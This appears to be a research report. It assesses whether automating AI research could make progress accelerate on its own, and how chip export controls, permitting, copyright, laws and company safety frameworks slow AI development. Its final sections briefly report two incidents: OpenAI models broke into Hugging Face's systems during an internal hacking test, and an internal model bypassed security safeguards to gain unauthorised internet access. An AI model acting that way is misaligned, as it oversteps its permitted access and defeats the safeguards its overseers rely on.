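If AI systems can do research, a laboratory can use computing power to supply research labour. Better algorithms then make these systems more capable and cheaper to run, which helps them find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this loop a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps getting faster without any growth in chips or human staff. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, although most people use the term more loosely.

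A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from a dataset only once, and after they have made the easy improvements, each further one takes more effort.

Whitfill and Wu calculated when using AI to do AI research would make progress accelerate, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is above one, AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, and progress accelerates if growth in the AI workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the elasticity is below one, the fixed number of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made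 the next much easier to find. In that case, a human team of constant size would also make discoveries at an ever faster rate, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

More efficient software could loosen that cap by letting the same chips run more AI researchers and more experiments. But this helps only if small experiments are informative. If researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest training run, better software makes the tests and the run more powerful by the same factor, so the number of full-scale tests stays the same.

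Even a firm cap could allow a very large speed-up. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an economists' formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster.

### The threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

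r × u × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which software efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The term u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index, and c is the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.718).

Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. In Epoch AI's data, c is about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This is the threshold of 15 percent per point.

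To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, in which case the true value is even further below the threshold.

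However, the threshold is uncertain. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year across all stages of training, as Anson Ho guesses, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the estimated 9. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they were, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute it used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The productivity figure is uncertain too. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. A self-sustaining acceleration remains possible, though most of the evidence still suggests that the loop is too weak.

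Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up some parts of research far more than others, which could cause temporary bursts of faster progress. For example, if a training program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better low-level code can at most double its efficiency. AI agents might achieve that quickly, but progress would then slow until they could speed up other parts of research too.

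### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli studies the same feedback loop but separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

In this model, whether progress accelerates depends on which improves more slowly, AI's efficiency or its capability. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but the work that still needs people limits overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

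Tadepalli calculated a return to research for each kind of improvement. Progress accelerates only if this return exceeds 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, so each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain that corresponds to a return of 1.

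The return for capability is much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli estimated it from the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023, attributing 46 percent of that growth to better software. The lengths of METR's 96 tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This last step is the weakest, because METR chose those tasks to test AI models, and they may not reflect how AI researchers divide their working hours.

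Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range of plausible values.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Small changes in the assumptions also matter. If research inputs tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the efficiency return would be 0.84 and the loop would fade.

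The model includes the inference compute that runs AI researchers, but not the compute used for training or experiments. It can therefore show whether AI labour could replace human labour, but not whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the loop. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only an efficiency gain, and assumes that AI never fully automates research. Leaving out training and experimental compute makes acceleration look more likely than it is, while the other two simplifications could make it look less likely.

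### Choosing better experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal is directly relevant to that first omission, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. They wrote eight research problems in areas such as selecting training text and fine-tuning models. In each run, the model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip.

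They also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts did, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. Between 2023 and December 2025, the efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months, and since then it has doubled about every three months.

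This is strong evidence that AI can save experimental compute, at least on small problems with quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency roughly halved, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

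The quality of the final results improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. Models have mostly become faster at reaching good solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a wholly new component. The human experts did not invent any either, so this is weaker evidence against AI creativity than it may seem. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent something new.

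Cunningham and colleagues had left research taste for later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn also added their result to that group's formula. Since December 2025, efficiency in choosing experiments has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on Epoch AI's index, or about 15 percent per point on a logarithmic scale. If AI ran a laboratory entirely and the same rate held at frontier scale, progress would sustain its own acceleration under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible.

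The result changes considerably if a third of research spending still goes to people. The loop then cannot sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the total. Laboratories have probably been in that position, since pay has been around a third of costs and most research compute has gone to experiments. They would no longer be in it if AI replaced most of the staff.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

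Forecasters who expect automated research to overcome the limits on compute can be right even if the elasticity is one or less, provided AI labour makes experiments productive enough for long enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli lists several estimates of the return to software research, for which the threshold is also 1. Ho and Whitfill found 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, while a study of computer chess found 0.83. All the estimates have wide ranges, and a return above 1 is enough for acceleration only if a shortage of chips for experiments does not slow research.

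Patel adds that general learning methods carry over from tasks with clear scores to other work. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved useful for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, then found that the models had also improved at many other tasks. Patel therefore expects that AI that is good mainly at AI research could bring as much progress in one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

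Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it slightly more likely than not that laboratories will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate greatly after that, and weaknesses such as needing too much data to disappear fairly quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the group's forecasting model, using Kokotajlo's assumptions. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone kept speeding up progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes models improve just as fast at choosing research problems, which TasteVal does not measure.

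Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

In an interview for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the disputed idea as a loop in which AI improves its use of a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data by many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades.

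Researchers who expect a large speed-up may still doubt that it will lead to a runaway loop. In the discussion that 张 summarises, Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill all thought AI researchers could plausibly become ten times as productive within two years. Millidge still thought a self-driving loop would be hard to achieve, because the AI would have to set goals, pursue them, judge the results and set new goals for a long time without going off course. O'Neill doubted that today's AI could invent the new methods it might need to go further. He argued that the decision to train networks to predict large amounts of text came from human intuition, not from optimising a known target.

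Erdil's caution seems better supported for a loop with a fixed supply of chips, because TasteVal's experiments were small and nobody knows the elasticity at frontier scale. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is not decisive, because Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly. There will be a clearer test if the laboratories' compute growth slows to the pace of chip production while their AI research workforce keeps expanding.

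## Government limits on chips, building sites and training data

Governance can be seen as a limit on data, model architecture and compute, since a developer cannot add it to a training run the way it can add chips or text. An export rule reduces the number of chips a laboratory can get, a planning refusal removes a building site, and a copyright ruling can raise the price of books. On this view, listing governance as a separate limit counts the same shortage twice.

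Governance is arguably also an input. A data centre needs a building permit and a grid connection, and companies won't spend billions without courts that enforce contracts. Sastry and colleagues point out that governments also pay for computing capacity and subsidise access to it. More of this kind of governance could speed up progress, as more of any scarce input does. Some rules, such as a ban on releasing a model, don't work through the other inputs, so more chips would not offset them.

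A government rule that makes chips, building sites or training data scarcer slows AI progress only if that input is what currently limits it. Limits on electricity, for example, do little to slow a laboratory that is still waiting for its chips.

### How the chip controls work

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a natural experiment on how compute affects AI progress, because Chinese developers lost access to the best chips while their competitors kept it.

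Exporting a chip requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, if the chip is fast enough and the buyer or destination is on a restricted list. The policy has changed often. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), chips well suited to running finished models continued to reach China until 2025 because officials took months to act on warnings. In January 2026 BIS loosened the policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for these chips, but it now reviews applications case by case, provided the exporter certifies, among other things, that American customers have enough supply.

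Chinese companies also found ways to get chips abroad. Quartz (2026) describes a possible gap that opened in May 2025, when the US government stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing rule. Chinese companies may then have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, guidance from BIS (2026) stated that sales to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries in other countries, had needed a licence all along.

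A laboratory in Beijing can also rent chips in another country and train a model on them without importing anything. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes.

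An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would take about a year to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and more than 50 years to do a run the size of Grok 4's, so the rule leaves room for experiments but not for frontier training.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites. The rule also applies if an operator starts renting to Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require licences, with an exception for many American companies. The rule could not have affected any model released by early December 2026.

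### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is about seven times as large. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one.

The gap is wider at individual sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. From Huawei's chip sales when each building opened, they estimated that the three operating buildings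 held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type.

An Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

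Electricity supply does not limit China's AI progress. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of Chinese power generation. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that some provinces, including Inner Mongolia, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Cheap power helps Huawei's customers run its less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

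Huawei cannot quickly fill the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips would also do less computation per gigabyte of memory.

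### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare a Chinese model with the date on which an American model first performed equally well.

| Assessment | Model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 benchmarks, some private | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | about 6 months |
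| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best open models | Epoch AI's index and METR's data | 4 to 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Benchmark scores | 93 days |

The choice of tests explains the gap between the first two rows. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some private ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known public set of science questions, compared with 91 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably more accurate.

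DeepSeek-V4-Pro's eight-month lag corresponds to a score 460 points below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. A gap of that size means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

A later evaluation by CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with American models released four and six months earlier. The figures from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cover open models, which anyone can download, from any country. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used only cybersecurity tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted, for each open model, the days since the best closed models had the same score.

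It is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against tracking it with one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects what was difficult for models when it was written. Once both sides score near the top, the gap seems to close.

### Whether chips explain the lag

If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. At that pace, a developer with equally good methods but only a seventh to a ninth of the leaders' compute would be 9 to 11 months behind. The measured lags are mostly shorter, so Chinese laboratories must be making up for some of their shortfall in compute.

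National totals may also be a poor guide to how much compute one laboratory has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that performance depends on the compute in a single project, and both countries divide their chips among many companies. A country with fewer chips could partly catch up by pooling them.

Other shortages could cause the same lag. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese laboratories are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang says that American companies earn far more from AI and use the money to attract talented engineers, including many from China. The effects of these advantages are hard to separate from those of the controls, because some of the engineers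 move to work with more compute.

In Raschka's data, Amazon's Ergo, the best American model available for download, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy the best chips legally, so a lag of several months can occur without export controls. However, Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, put into its best model.

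#### Distillation from American models

Chinese developers may also have caught up by training on the output of American models. Fedasiuk (2026) makes this charge in the title of *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, and DeepSeek's use of compute is consistent with it. CAISI rates DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Estimates for the two models suggest that V4-Pro's pre-training took only about a tenth as much compute. That implies a gain in compute efficiency of roughly 30-fold a year, three times Anson Ho's best guess for software progress in general. Better methods and copying could each account for some of the gain, and the figure leaves out the compute DeepSeek used after pre-training.

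Moonshot considers its Kimi K3 model comparable to Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). But a joint British and American test found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer can easily collect answers to ordinary questions, but answers that show how to carry out hard cyberattacks are rarer, and American companies try to block them. However, Moonshot might simply have trained Kimi K3 less on cybersecurity.

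If distillation is important, the measured lag understates how much the chip shortage holds China back, and a Chinese laboratory could stay close behind the leaders for years and still struggle to overtake them.

#### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Some observers think the controls helped Chinese developers by forcing them to economise. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry, together with government policy, have pushed developers towards other kinds of progress. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives examples of how Chinese companies serve more users with each chip. DeepSeek's very small caches are also consistent with this view.

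The account is probably true, but it doesn't show that the controls failed. SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still served most of its users with Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. These problems suggest that the chip shortage constrains Chinese developers. Chinese laboratories also publish many of their methods, so American competitors can make the same efficiency gains on far more chips.

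According to RAND, chip limits appear to have little effect on models because a country short of chips overall can still gather enough for one good training run. The shortage does more damage to other work, such as running experiments and serving customers, which benchmark scores don't capture.

Loosening the controls would test how much they matter. The Washington think tank IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories could use H200-class chips to build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money. Three million H200s would have about 37 times the capacity of Horinger. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, they would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

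The controls have probably slowed China without slowing the world frontier much. While TSMC's advanced lines are full, Nvidia can use the capacity freed by not making a chip for China to make one for another customer, possibly a leading American laboratory. The frontier still loses the research that Chinese laboratories would have done and published with more compute. Nobody has measured this loss, but it is unlikely to be zero, since developers elsewhere have adopted DeepSeek's methods.

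### Permits, grid connections and local opposition

In the United States, a data centre usually needs land-use approval from the local authority, an air-quality permit for its generators, and a utility's agreement to supply power. Each decision gives opponents a chance to object, commonly about electricity bills, water and noise. The utility must also study whether the grid can carry the load, and the queue for these studies is longer because developers often apply in several places at once.

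Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months. About three-quarters of the $98 billion was for delayed projects, which may still go ahead. In January 2026, the data service Heatmap Pro reported that developers had cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power.

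That is nearly a quarter of the 20 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. The actual loss is smaller than this comparison suggests, because large sites take years to reach full size, some of the cancelled ones would have failed anyway, and some developers redesign their projects or look for other sites. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project in August 2025, the developer redesigned it to use less water and pursued the same site under county rules. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that autumn and looked for another in the region.

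Refusals to approve building sites therefore delay particular companies at particular places, mostly by months. They would slow frontier AI progress if they left chips without power. This seems less likely in 2026, when chips are scarcer than electricity, but could become more likely if TSMC's supply catches up with demand in 2027.

A limit on grid connections can have a larger effect on a small country. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and for several years the grid operator accepted almost no new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator ended the freeze but required new sites to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. During the freeze, cloud companies could build elsewhere in Europe, so it reduced construction in Ireland but probably had very little effect on world capacity.

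Governments also speed up building. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 shortens federal environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or cost at least $500 million, and opens federal land to them. The next day, the Department of Energy named four of its sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the federal regulator to standardise grid connections for customers above 20 megawatts, and to limit connection studies to 60 days for customers willing to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

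Federal orders can't make a town rezone its farmland, however, and most of the cancelled projects failed at the local level. State rules can both burden developers and help them. A 2025 Texas law requires customers with loads of 75 megawatts or more to pay for grid studies and say whether they have applied elsewhere in the state. These requirements raise the cost of each application but remove speculative projects from the queue, so serious developers may connect sooner.

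### Copyright and access to the web

Copyright law affects the price of data more than the amount that exists. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and developers argue that training qualifies. Courts have partly agreed.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. He also ruled that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so damages for the roughly 480,000 books in the case could have reached about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book.

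At around 100,000 tokens per book, the settlement comes to about $31,000 per million tokens. DeepSeek's dataset of 33 trillion tokens would cost about $1 trillion at that rate, which no developer could afford for ordinary training text. But the settlement was compensation for piracy, and a second-hand copy costs a few dollars. The ruling helps explain why AI companies now buy old books in bulk. The settlement equalled the cost of roughly four weeks of Anthropic's computing power in early 2026.

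Other judges have been less favourable to developers. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors suing Meta had given too little evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases. In February 2025 another court had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In January 2026 music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion over about 20,000 songs.

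European courts have focused on what models contain. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the rights to nine German songs because its models had memorised the lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, since it does not store the pictures it was trained on. Getty Images, the claimant, had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside Britain. Developers can therefore avoid some national rules by training in another country.

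Licences are a cheaper way to settle whether developers may train on valuable sources. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year, and Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth $250 million over five years. These sums are small beside the tens of billions that leading laboratories spend on chips, but few start-ups or universities could afford many such agreements.

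Website owners can also turn crawlers away. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that in a single year new restrictions had closed off about 5 percent of the text in C4, a large web dataset, and 28 percent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore these restrictions, which are only requests. But in July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each visit.

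Blocking access to text does not remove the copies developers already have, so it mostly affects new text and companies that start collecting late. It does little to slow progress at the frontier while general text is not the main shortage. Stricter rules could matter more around 2028, when the largest training runs may need most of the usable text on the web. They could matter sooner in fields such as medicine, where much of the best material is already behind paywalls.

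## Rules and company decisions that delay training or release

A law or a company's own policy can stop a developer from training a stronger model, releasing a finished one or using it for certain work. Governance can therefore slow AI progress without reducing the supply of chips, building sites or text.

### Training, release and use

Delaying one of training, release or use does not necessarily delay the other two. In June 2024 Meta postponed the release of its AI assistant in the European Union because the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta launched the assistant there nine months later, and in the meantime it trained new models and served users elsewhere.

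The capability frontier includes unreleased models, so holding back a finished model does not lower it. The developer loses revenue, but it keeps the chips that would have served customers for its own use, and competitors cannot train on the model's answers. A delayed release may therefore slow the developer's rivals more than it slows the developer.

A rule that covers only public release does not stop a laboratory from using an unreleased model to write code, choose experiments and produce training data for its successor. Such a rule also does not prevent accidents inside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

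### Laws and agreements in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to start a training run, but they must notify the Commission of a model that meets this threshold, test it for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model from the EU market.

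*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis which found that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. Regulators have yet to work out what the Act's duties mean in practice for these systems.

The EU AI Act also sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement makes it easier for European organisations to use AI but has little effect on how fast laboratories train it.

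In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have since taken the lead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Quartz, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has cited both laws as early templates. California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $60 billion in annual revenue earns in about nine minutes.

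Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House had also planned to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, which could delay releases directly.

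| Instrument | Trigger | Force in December 2026 | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP | Binding | Release in the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Type of use | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Use |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked | Reporting of training |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Binding | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Starts in January 2027 | Disclosure |
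| White House Accord | Company signed it | Voluntary | Internal controls |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Results of capability tests | Mostly voluntary | Training, release and use |

### Safety frameworks and outside assessors

A safety framework is a company's own rules for which safeguards it needs once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "high" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "critical" rating requires them during development too. Frameworks can therefore stop training, which none of the laws in the table does directly. Their weakness is that the company writes the rules, judges whether its model has reached a threshold, and can change that threshold. California's SB 53 helps a little by making it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework.

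A critical rating does not always keep a model from customers. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report, links to a November item about OpenAI launching GPT-6 Cyber, a model with a critical rating for cybersecurity.

Outside assessors now carry out some checks inside AI companies on whether the companies follow their own rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with four assessors and can delay their publications. The assessors can reveal that a company has ignored its own rules, but the company still decides whether a training run goes ahead.

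### How long real delays have lasted

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. The best-documented recent delays began in August 2026, when tests of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model produced worrying results. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability and slowed work on the model. On 18 August, the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models while it tightened security in its research environments. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, though smaller runs and tests continued.

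Astra was on sale within five weeks of the first warning. By 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had described heavy demand for it.

OpenAI paused again that month, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its strongest models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it did so because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The newsletter Moveable Feed relays reports in *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) that OpenAI also cancelled a model release in late September after its researchers raised concerns. The evidence for the cancellation is weaker, and it may be part of the same episode.

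Unlike the other delays, Anthropic's did not follow an incident. The company moved the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Yicai reports that Anthropic will wait longer if the model does not meet its safety standard by then. It also reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

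| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Release of the full GPT-2 | Research | 9 months |
| Meta, 2024 to 2025 | Use of its assistant in the EU | Training, and use elsewhere | 9 months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models | Smaller runs and tests | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and tests | Open-ended |
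| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | Sales of released models | Not stated |
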